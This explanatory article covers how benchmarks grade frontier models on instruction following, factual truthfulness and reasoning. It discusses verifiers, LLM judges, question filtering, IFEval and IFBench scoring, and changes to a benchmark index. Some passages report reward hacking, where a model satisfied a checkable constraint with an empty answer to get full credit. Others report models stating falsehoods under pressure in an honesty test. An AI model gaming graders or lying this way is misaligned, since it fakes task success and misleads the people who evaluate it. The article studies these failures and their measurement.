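# Benchmarks for instruction following, factual truthfulness and logical reasoning in frontier AI models, and how the three trade off

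## What are the three dimensions, and how can an answer fail on one alone?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to write responses to written prompts. Developers and outside evaluators compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, each with a rule for scoring the response. Benchmarks test frontier models, the most capable of their time, on abilities that include instruction following, factual truthfulness and logical reasoning.

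Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, within any limits it sets on form, length or content. Factual truthfulness means making only true claims about the world, so a model that declines a question because it does not know the answer is still truthful. Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from the premises, whether or not the premises are true.

A good answer usually shows all three at once, which makes them easy to run together. A single prompt can demand all three:

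> Which was completed first, the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower, and by how many years? Answer in one sentence without commas.

Workers finished the bridge in 1883 and the tower in 1889, so the bridge came first by six years. Here are four responses a model might give.

| | Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The Brooklyn Bridge came first by six years because workers finished it in 1883 and the Eiffel Tower in 1889. | pass | pass | pass |
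| Comma | The Brooklyn Bridge came first by six years, because workers finished it in 1883 and the Eiffel Tower in 1889. | fail | pass | pass |
| Wrong date | The Brooklyn Bridge came first by four years because workers finished it in 1883 and the Eiffel Tower in 1887. | pass | fail | pass |
| Wrong subtraction | The Brooklyn Bridge came first by seven years because workers finished it in 1883 and the Eiffel Tower in 1889. | pass | dates true, difference false | fail |

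The comma response is the simplest case. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits a typical prompt into a request, which sets the task, and one or more constraints, which set conditions on the response. Here the request is the question about the two structures, and the constraints are "one sentence" and "without commas". The comma response breaks the second constraint but gets everything else right.

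Instruction following is separate from truthfulness only if it means addressing the request and keeping to its constraints, with the correctness of the content judged under truthfulness and reasoning. Otherwise, the wrong-date response could also count as disobeying the prompt, since the user wanted the real gap, and every factual error would be a failure to follow instructions.

The wrong-subtraction response doesn't fit the table neatly. Its dates are true, but "seven years" is false, so a strict grader would also fail it on truthfulness. To fail on reasoning alone, a response needs a true conclusion that does not follow, such as "The Eiffel Tower is taller so the Brooklyn Bridge came first by six years." Both claims are true, but the tower's height has no bearing on the bridge's date.

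### Valid and sound arguments

The philosophical terms "valid" and "sound" describe the difference between the wrong-date response and the wrong-subtraction response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Its example is an argument that every toaster can travel through time, because every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold can travel through time. The argument is valid, but its premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

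The wrong-date response has the same fault in a less obvious form. It takes as premises that the bridge dates from 1883 and the tower from 1887, the year work on the tower began. The gap would be four years if both dates were right, so the argument is valid, but it is unsound because the tower's date is wrong. The wrong-subtraction response is also unsound, because its premises are true but its subtraction is invalid.

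A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument can have one too, which matters for grading. A model that wrongly dated the bridge to 1873 and the tower to 1879 would still arrive at six years. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) covering every pairing of valid or invalid form with a true or false conclusion. One example has the premises "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats" and the conclusion "some dogs are canines", which is true but does not follow from them.

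Models produce such arguments unprompted. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) shows GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, reaching the correct conclusion on a deduction puzzle from the *ProofWriter* set. Its fluent reasoning brought in unsupported information twice and contradicted the premises once. A grader that checked only the conclusion would have found no error.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness concerns the relation between a statement and the world. Honesty concerns the relation between a statement and what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) sets the two out as conditions on every statement S that a system might make, and adds a third condition for belief:

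- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest (it states only what it believes) and undeluded (it believes only what is true) must also be truthful. A system that is only honest can still state falsehoods, because its beliefs may be wrong. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, so a test of truthfulness also has to track how often a model gives a useful answer.

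Whether language models believe anything is disputed, but researchers can give belief a working definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first give a model a reason to say something false about a matter of fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and compare that belief with what the model said under pressure. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887, in a brochure whose readers will take the date as fact. It has made an honest mistake if it also gives 1887 each time it is asked neutrally, but it has lied if its neutral answer is 1889.

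True statements can also be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and Mary replies that he has been ill for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A fact-check of her reply would find no error.

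Benchmarks of factual truthfulness mostly do not measure whether a model believes what it says. *Truthful AI* gives two reasons for this approach. Outsiders can compare a statement with the evidence, but they cannot reliably read the beliefs of an arbitrary system. A rule that enforced honesty alone could also reward a system for coming to believe whatever was convenient to say. A truthfulness score is therefore a poor measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present truthfulness as honesty, which makes a model that merely knows more facts appear more honest.

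### How a benchmark grades a response

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the stored one exactly. A prompt with its scoring rule is called an item. The bridge question becomes an item once someone decides how to score it, and the main choices are a program, another language model or a human reader. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, all published up to 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings.

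A verifier is a program that checks a response. For the comma constraint, it needs only a line or two of code to search the text for a comma, and it will not get that wrong. But it ignores everything it isn't written to check, so the response "Hello." passes both constraints of the bridge question. Yoon and colleagues saw the same problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When they asked for a response containing exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the verifier gave it full credit. Without that constraint, the model had given a full explanation. A verifier also can't check anything that doesn't show in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace in the output that code could check.

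Verifiers that compare a response with a stored reference answer make a different mistake, which is to reject correct responses. *TinyV* (2025) describes a checker that marks "f(x)=2x" wrong because the reference has a space between the 2 and the x. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which gathers studies of such errors, puts the precision of rule-based checkers in mathematics at 0.99 or more, meaning that almost everything they accept is right. It puts their average recall at 0.86 to 0.93, meaning that they reject between 7 and 14 of every 100 right answers. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. False acceptances are rarer, but one checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or larger.

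The reference answer may be wrong. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The official answer is oganesson, but chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, and it exists only as a handful of atoms made in laboratories. The answer to the bridge question is also imprecise. The bridge opened on 24 May 1883 and the tower was completed on 31 March 1889, about five years and ten months later. "Six" comes from subtracting calendar years, and a verifier with only "six" in its key would fail a model that gave the more exact answer.

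An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response, handles all these variations in wording. It would treat "6 years" and "half a dozen years" as the same answer. This flexibility can also make a judge too lenient. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly right. Features unrelated to quality, such as a response's length or its position in a pair, also affect judgments.

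Some of these biases affect one dimension in particular. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks faulty steps when the final result is right. This would hide reasoning failures that leave the conclusion true. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports research in which judges, unlike human readers, marked down expressions of uncertainty, which works against a model that admits it does not know. Using a different judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when different companies had built them.

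Evaluators can limit a judge's discretion with a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one response. A rubric for the bridge question might ask whether the response is one sentence without commas, whether both dates are right, and whether the stated gap follows from the stated dates. The last criterion is the useful one because it lets the response with the wrong date fail on fact but pass on reasoning. The grading instructions in *IF-RewardBench* (2026) call for one verdict per constraint and treat any omission as a failure. Vague criteria undo much of the benefit. They lead judges to vary in strictness from one response to the next, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). Its suggested remedies include checking the judge against human experts and allowing it to answer "Unknown".

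### How training uses the same graders

After its first training on raw text, a model continues a passage more readily than it answers a question, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on prompts paired with good responses to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the score comes from a verifier, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to constraints like "without commas". A short program checks each constraint, and the results are added up to give the reward.

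A blind spot in the grader then becomes something the model can learn to exploit, which is known as reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the response. Then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The left side is the probability of a response given the whole prompt. On the right, the first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and the second is the probability of the response given the request alone. A verifier for the comma constraint rewards only the first factor, so training on it can push a model towards "Hello."

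Reinforcement learning also plays a large part in producing reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the bridge question, a model might recall each date, subtract 1883 from 1889 and then write its answer. The technique began as a way of prompting. Lambert recounts that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to make older models write out intermediate steps. Graders can inspect the chain of thought as well as the answer, though some developers keep it hidden.

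### Whether the score measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly, and Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks. They warn that a test item can require skills it is not meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a particular output format, which can cause a model that has the right answer to fail.

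Suppose an evaluator used the bridge question to test reasoning and accepted only "6" as the answer. A model that subtracts correctly would still fail if it had the wrong date for the tower, or if it wrote "six". Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and allowing retries when only the format is wrong.

A model could also pass without reasoning, by recalling a sentence from its training text that gave the gap. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by removing the premises from a question. If a model still beats chance, it is answering partly from prior knowledge. *JustLogic*'s own items avoid the problem by using premises that mostly do not match the real world, which the model must accept for the sake of argument. The bridge question would need a similar change. If the model were told to suppose that the bridge dates from 1850 and the tower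 from 1867, remembering the real dates would no longer help it reach seventeen.

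## How do evaluators decide which failures to test for?

A response to the bridge question could fail in many ways that the table of four responses did not show, such as being rude, citing a source that does not exist, or using words the reader does not know. A benchmark can test for only some of these failures, so its creators have to choose. They mostly do this in one of four ways: drawing up a taxonomy from theory, collecting requests and complaints from users, keeping the questions that current models get wrong, or picking fields of work by their economic importance. Each method misses some failures, and these omissions can change which model scores highest.

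### Taxonomies drawn up from theory

*Harness-IF* (2026) tests whether coding agents, which are models that write and edit software over many steps, obey instructions. It tags each of its 642 constraints along eight axes. One axis sorts the constraints into seven families, such as code style, workflow and tool use. Another records whether a constraint matches the model's default behavior, opposes it or does neither. This distinction is useful because a model that ignored every instruction would still satisfy the constraints that match its default behavior.

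A grid like this shows its creators where they have no test. The 642 constraints fill roughly 420 cells. Some of the other cells are combinations that make no sense, and some have too few constraints. But the grid has no cell for a failure that nobody thought of, and it doesn't show how often each failure happens to real users, so a rare failure can take up as much of the test as a common one. Even a failure with its own tag may go untested. *Harness-IF* has a category for constraints that only a human can judge, but currently leaves it out of the scoring.

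### Requests and complaints from users

IFBench tests whether models follow constraints that code can check. Pyatkin and colleagues chose some of these constraints by asking people outside the team what kinds they had tried with language models, and wrote others by hand to cover core skills such as counting and copying. They then attached the constraints to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Human annotators checked that each pairing made sense, since a constraint about code does not fit a request for a summary. The finished benchmark has 58 constraints spread over 300 prompts.

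Users can only complain about failures they notice. They can easily see a comma in a response that should have none, but they can't recognize a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower just by looking at it. A list of failures based on complaints is therefore likely to contain more broken instructions than false statements. It also depends on who used the chatbot or answered the researchers.

Pyatkin and colleagues excluded more failures from IFBench at the next step by keeping only constraints that they could easily check with a Python function. They acknowledge in a footnote that not every constraint users set is simple to check this way. Suppose one user complains that a model used commas after being told not to, and another that it used jargon after being asked to write for a ten-year-old. Only the first complaint becomes a test, since no short program can tell whether a child would understand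 a text. A model that avoided commas but used jargon would then score 100%, and one that did the reverse would score 0%, though each ignored one of the two requests.

The constraints left after this step are narrow. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 code-checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from a training set called *VerInstruct*. Three types make up 71.5% of them: including a given word or phrase, writing a set number of paragraphs, and beginning with given words. All eleven types concern which text appears, where it appears, or how many words, sentences, lines or paragraphs there are. The paper uses rubrics and an overall quality score for everything else. An evaluator could restore the jargon complaint in the same way, but the scores would then include the judge's errors.

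### Questions that current models get wrong

A question that every model answers correctly doesn't show which ones are better. Many evaluators therefore test candidate questions on existing models and drop the easy ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this for *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall, testing each question on models from many frontier laboratories.

The danger is easiest to see with a single filtering model. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. The questions then divide evenly:

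| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 250 | 250 |
| A wrong | 250 | 250 |

If an evaluator keeps only the questions A fails, only the bottom row remains. A now scores 0% and B scores 50%, though the two are equally able. The filter also lowers the scores of models that resemble A. Suppose model C is closely related to A. It also answers half of the original questions correctly, and its result matches A's, right or wrong, on 80% of them. C scores 20% on the questions that remain.

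*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found the same effect in older models. The researchers filtered sets of language-understanding questions with one model at a time. Stronger filtering models produced sets that were harder for every model, but could be unfairly hard for models that shared a pretrained base with the filter. On two of the sets, scores clustered between 35% and 45%, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. The scores were so close together that a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking.

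Evaluators can reduce the penalty by filtering with a panel of models, but Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why some of it remains. For example, a panel of four might keep a question if fewer than half of its members answer it correctly. When exactly one of three members answers correctly, the question is kept if the fourth member fails and removed if the fourth passes. A member's vote can therefore remove only questions that member gets right. If all four members are right half the time, independently of one another, each scores 20% on the remaining questions, while an equally able model outside the panel scores 50%. With eight members under the same rule, each scores about 31%.

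Real models share many of their errors, so these figures exaggerate the advantage of an outsider. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that panel members were also penalized on answers they gave in a different prompt format, which the vote had not used. Giving half the panel's seats to one family of models slightly disadvantaged that family's other models. In the filter for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, descendants of Meta's Llama 2 held half the votes. Model rankings on that test changed mainly among those descendants and among models that scored close to chance. Li established no reversals among the filtering models and systems not derived from them. A filter that uses models from many laboratories is therefore unlikely to overturn one frontier model's clear lead over an unrelated one, though it could distort a close result.

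Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. It fails 190 of those and appears to fail all 50 with wrong keys. Among the 240 questions kept, 21% have wrong keys, up from 5% in the full set.

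Faults in benchmark tasks are common enough to matter. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, drawn from five frontier release reports and from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The agent also makes mistakes. On one coding benchmark, 58% to 71% of its findings matched faults the maintainers had already fixed, though they had not fixed everything, so some of the other findings may also be correct. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores on two prominent coding benchmarks by nearly 10%.

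Removing only the easiest questions from a benchmark still changes what a score means. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a subset of *CritPt v2*, which has 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the subset in October 2026 with 72%. A model with that score that also solved the other 30 would have 84% on the full set.

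### Fields with economic weight

AA-Omniscience's questions come from business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they matter to the economy, use language models heavily and increasingly, and depend on precise facts. The domains together accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. An automated agent wrote the 6,000 original questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics and revised ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

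Wages are a poor guide to what people ask or how much harm a wrong answer might do. Someone who asks how to care for a sick parent or repair a roof earns nothing for the work, and wages in one country are weak evidence about jobs elsewhere. Requiring short, exact answers, such as a date, a name or the heating value of coal coke, narrows the test further. A lawyer might worry more about a model that names a real case but misstates the court's decision, an error that a question asking only for the name would not catch.

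AA-Omniscience combines two methods. It selects domains by economic weight and then filters the questions for difficulty, so a model's error rate on the legal questions does not estimate how often it would be wrong in a law office.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark creators justify such choices. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that clearly did not fit. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The reviewers answered the same 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its creators defined what it measured and where its items came from.

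Bean and colleagues found that 55.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed used at least some targeted sampling, in which the creators define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. Many benchmarks instead used whatever data was easy to obtain, which requires less thought; 12.3% relied on such data entirely and a further 27.0% did so in part. One example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which students sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

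The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues apply to *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems. Three of the examples below come from GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that phenomenon | *GSM8K* also requires arithmetic, so its creators gave their model a calculator |
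| Build a representative set of items | 17.1% used any random sampling |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 38.2% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams |
| Prepare for contamination (test items in a model's training data) | Models did markedly worse on new questions similar to *GSM8K*'s |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | *GSM8K*'s creators did not |
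| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered evidence |

These counts are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, including many now used to rank frontier models.

### Which benchmarks developers adopt

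A benchmark has little influence unless developers report their scores on it. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in official reports up to August 2025. After 2023 the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and image understanding, along with tests of tool use, safety and instruction following. They adopted no new tests of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension, although researchers published several. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses may explain some of the interest in coding and tools.

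Developers also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. At least one of the three model families had scored above 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks, and most of the other 25 dated from 2025. A model's release report therefore emphasises failures that are still common and leaves out older ones, whether or not they still occur.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for 56 benchmarks in eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and finds only five of the benchmarks. Seven of the releases reported MMLU, the 2020 multiple-choice test on which MMLU-Pro is based, even though models had long been scoring above 80% on it.

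Developers who choose which scores to publish could choose flattering ones or train their models towards the tests they report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks for this by comparing two estimates of models' capabilities, one from benchmarks that frontier laboratories had reported and one from benchmarks they had not. Selective reporting or tuning should make the first estimate higher, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence of either. The check could easily miss tuning towards a few popular tests, because it grouped them with every benchmark that any laboratory had reported even once. Pyatkin and colleagues did find that most models had overfitted to the 25 constraint types in IFEval, the most widely used instruction-following benchmark.

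### How one index changed in a year

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single score, its Intelligence Index, and has changed the selection repeatedly. In late 2025 the index had ten components. Jackson and colleagues list IFBench among them, but not AA-Omniscience. A year later, the index included AA-Omniscience and no longer included IFBench.

The first overhaul of the index, version 4.0, came in January 2026. It removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. It added AA-Omniscience and kept IFBench. On 11 May, Ai2 (2026), the Seattle research institute that created IFBench, published an article on why Artificial Analysis used the test. In it, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said that developers cared a lot about whether models followed instructions. Most tests in the index saturated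 within about six months, Jackson said, but new frontier models still did not always do well on IFBench.

On 16 June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index, saying the benchmark was saturated and "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". The announcement gave no IFBench scores to support this and did not mention the view its employee had expressed five weeks earlier. The company said it would keep running the test and publishing results for new models. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason.

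Version 5.0 followed on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists IFBench among the additional evaluations that do not count towards the index. The table below lists the nine tests that do count, and its last column shows which of them have an instruction-following label in the company's test catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*.

| Test | Content | Weight | Labelled instruction following |
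|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | yes |
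| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | no |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall and hallucination | 15% | no |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | no |

Tests with an instruction-following label make up 65% of the index, so the ability still affects the total, but none of them measures it alone. An agent that fails a Terminal-Bench task might have ignored an instruction, reasoned badly or not known a command, and the score would be the same. Jackson said something similar in May, when IFBench was still in the index, noting that many other benchmarks captured instruction following only indirectly, through the answer format they required.

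Factual truthfulness still has a separate measure. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is, roughly, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that cut this rate from 60% to 20% with no other change would gain two points on the index. When version 5.0 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place with 58 points, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

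The publisher has also moved towards tests with secret questions or answers, to stop developers from gaming them. Such tests made up 20% of the index in June and 60% in October. But outsiders can't inspect secret material for the kind of faults that Wang and colleagues found.

HLE-Diamond, a refined selection from *Humanity's Last Exam*, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but scored 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. The even split gives them totals of 68% and 64%. If four-fifths of the questions had tested reasoning, the models would have been less than two points apart.

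## How is instruction following measured?

The simplest tests of instruction following add a constraint to an ordinary task and check the response with a short program. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and LLM judges, whose accuracy depends on the model used. They therefore excluded requests such as "write with a funny tone", because people disagree about what is funny. IFEval instead uses 25 types of constraint that code can check, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden word, no commas or a response entirely in capital letters.

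### Strict and loose scoring

Suppose an evaluator asks the bridge question with only the constraint "without commas". In Python, the strict check takes two lines:

```python
def strict(response):
    return "," not in response
```

Chat models often write a line like "Sure, here it is:" before they answer. That line contains a comma, so the response fails even if the answer below it has none. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compute a loose score, which forgives some common additions. Their program can make three edits to a response: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Making or skipping each edit gives 2³ = 8 versions, one of them unedited. The response passes if any version passes:

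```python
def loose(response):
    return any(v.strip() and strict(v) for v in versions(response))
```

`versions` produces the eight versions, and `v.strip()` skips any with no text left. Otherwise every one-line response would pass, since deleting its only line also deletes any commas. The response that began with "Sure, here it is:" now passes, because its only comma was in the first line.

Loose scoring also passes some responses that do break the instruction. If the limit is 20 words, a response of 30 words passes when 12 of them are in the first line. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that begins "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, a format that other programs read. The response fails the strict check and passes the loose one. A person would skip the extra line, but a program that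 expected only JSON would probably reject the whole response. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

### Hard and soft accuracy

When a prompt has several constraints, the evaluator also has to decide what a partial success is worth. Write sᵢ = 1 if the response meets constraint i and sᵢ = 0 if it does not. For n constraints,

hard accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

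soft accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose the bridge question has three constraints: one sentence, no commas and at most 25 words. The comma response from the opening table is one 20-word sentence with a comma. Its hard accuracy is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and its soft accuracy is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 67%.

IFEval's "prompt-level" accuracy is hard accuracy averaged over all prompts. Its "instruction-level" accuracy resembles soft accuracy but pools the constraints from every prompt. If a model meets the only constraint on one prompt and one of three on another, its average soft accuracy is 67%, but its instruction-level accuracy is 50%, because the model met two of the four constraints.

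Hard accuracy falls as prompts include more constraints, even if the model follows each one just as reliably. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability p, it meets all n with probability pⁿ.

| Constraints per prompt | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft accuracy, p = 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard accuracy, p = 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| Hard accuracy, p = 0.98 | 98% | 94% | 89% | 82% |

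In practice, failures tend to cluster. For example, a response in the wrong language might break several constraints at once. If a model satisfies each of three constraints 90% of the time, its hard accuracy could range from 70%, if no response breaks more than one constraint, to 90%, if the failures always coincide.

These choices change the published number considerably. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and a smaller Google model, PaLM 2 S, in 2023:

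| | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Two developers could report 77% and 85% for GPT-4 from the same responses, depending on how they scored them. Counting constraints separately changes the score more than loosening the check does, especially for the weaker model.

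### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval has 541 prompts, which Zhou and colleagues made by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. Because some combinations were impossible, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, they used a language model to find illogical ones. They also used the model to vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand.

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters, small by frontier standards, scored above 80%, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. On the 2026 leaderboard at LLM Stats, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B is first with 95.0%, ahead of the same company's Qwen3.7 Max with 94.3%, a difference of about four prompts.

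A model could score that highly because it has learned to follow constraints in general, or only these 25. The list is public, so a developer can generate any number of practice prompts from it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite one technical report that describes doing this, for the model Nemotron-4 340B.

IFBench helps separate the two explanations by keeping IFEval's format and scoring but using 58 new constraints. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires at least ten single-word palindromes of five letters or more. When IFBench was released in 2025, most models that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on it, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3 was an exception. Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Ai2, which also created IFBench, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

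Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but some of it must come from difficulty, because they deliberately included challenging constraints. Ten palindromes, for example, are harder to produce than a text without commas. More direct evidence of overfitting comes from one of their training experiments, in which models that practised a constraint with one range of numbers did worse when the test used another. A model that had learned what "at most N sentences" means should have handled a new N. How much of the 2025 gap came from overfitting is still unclear.

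The 300 prompts also come in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the task and its constraints together. In the multi-turn setting, the user sets the task, a model answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraints. The model under test produces only the rewrite, so it starts with a finished answer and mainly has to apply the constraints.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In May 2026, Ai2 published results that clustered by developer:

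| Models | IFBench score, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 | 82.9% and 81.3% |
| Three recent Google Gemini models | 77.1% to 78.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 75.9% and 73.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the Intelligence Index at the time, so general weakness does not explain its low score. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that laboratories focus on coding and tool use, where gains carry over to other tasks, but that this work rarely improves precise instruction following.

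The top score has barely changed since. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax-M3 tied for second at 82.9%. All three were available by mid-June, so no later model on the leaderboard has beaten them.

IFBench can still distinguish some frontier models, but not the leaders from one another. The gap of more than 20 points between Grok and Claude in May was far too large to be chance. But on 300 prompts, a score near 83% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the 0.4 points between first and second place amount to roughly one prompt. This makes the company's decision in June to drop IFBench as saturated easier to understand, though a benchmark is usually called saturated when nearly all the leading models score well.

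### Instructions that a program cannot check

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to test instructions about tone, style and other matters that code cannot judge. Human experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each, with up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. The rubric for a request about hiking trails in the Ozarks has seven criteria, which include recommending five to eight hikes, listing them from shortest to longest, replacing two trails from an earlier answer, and putting each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. A response that only bolded the names but met the other six criteria would have a soft accuracy of six out of seven.

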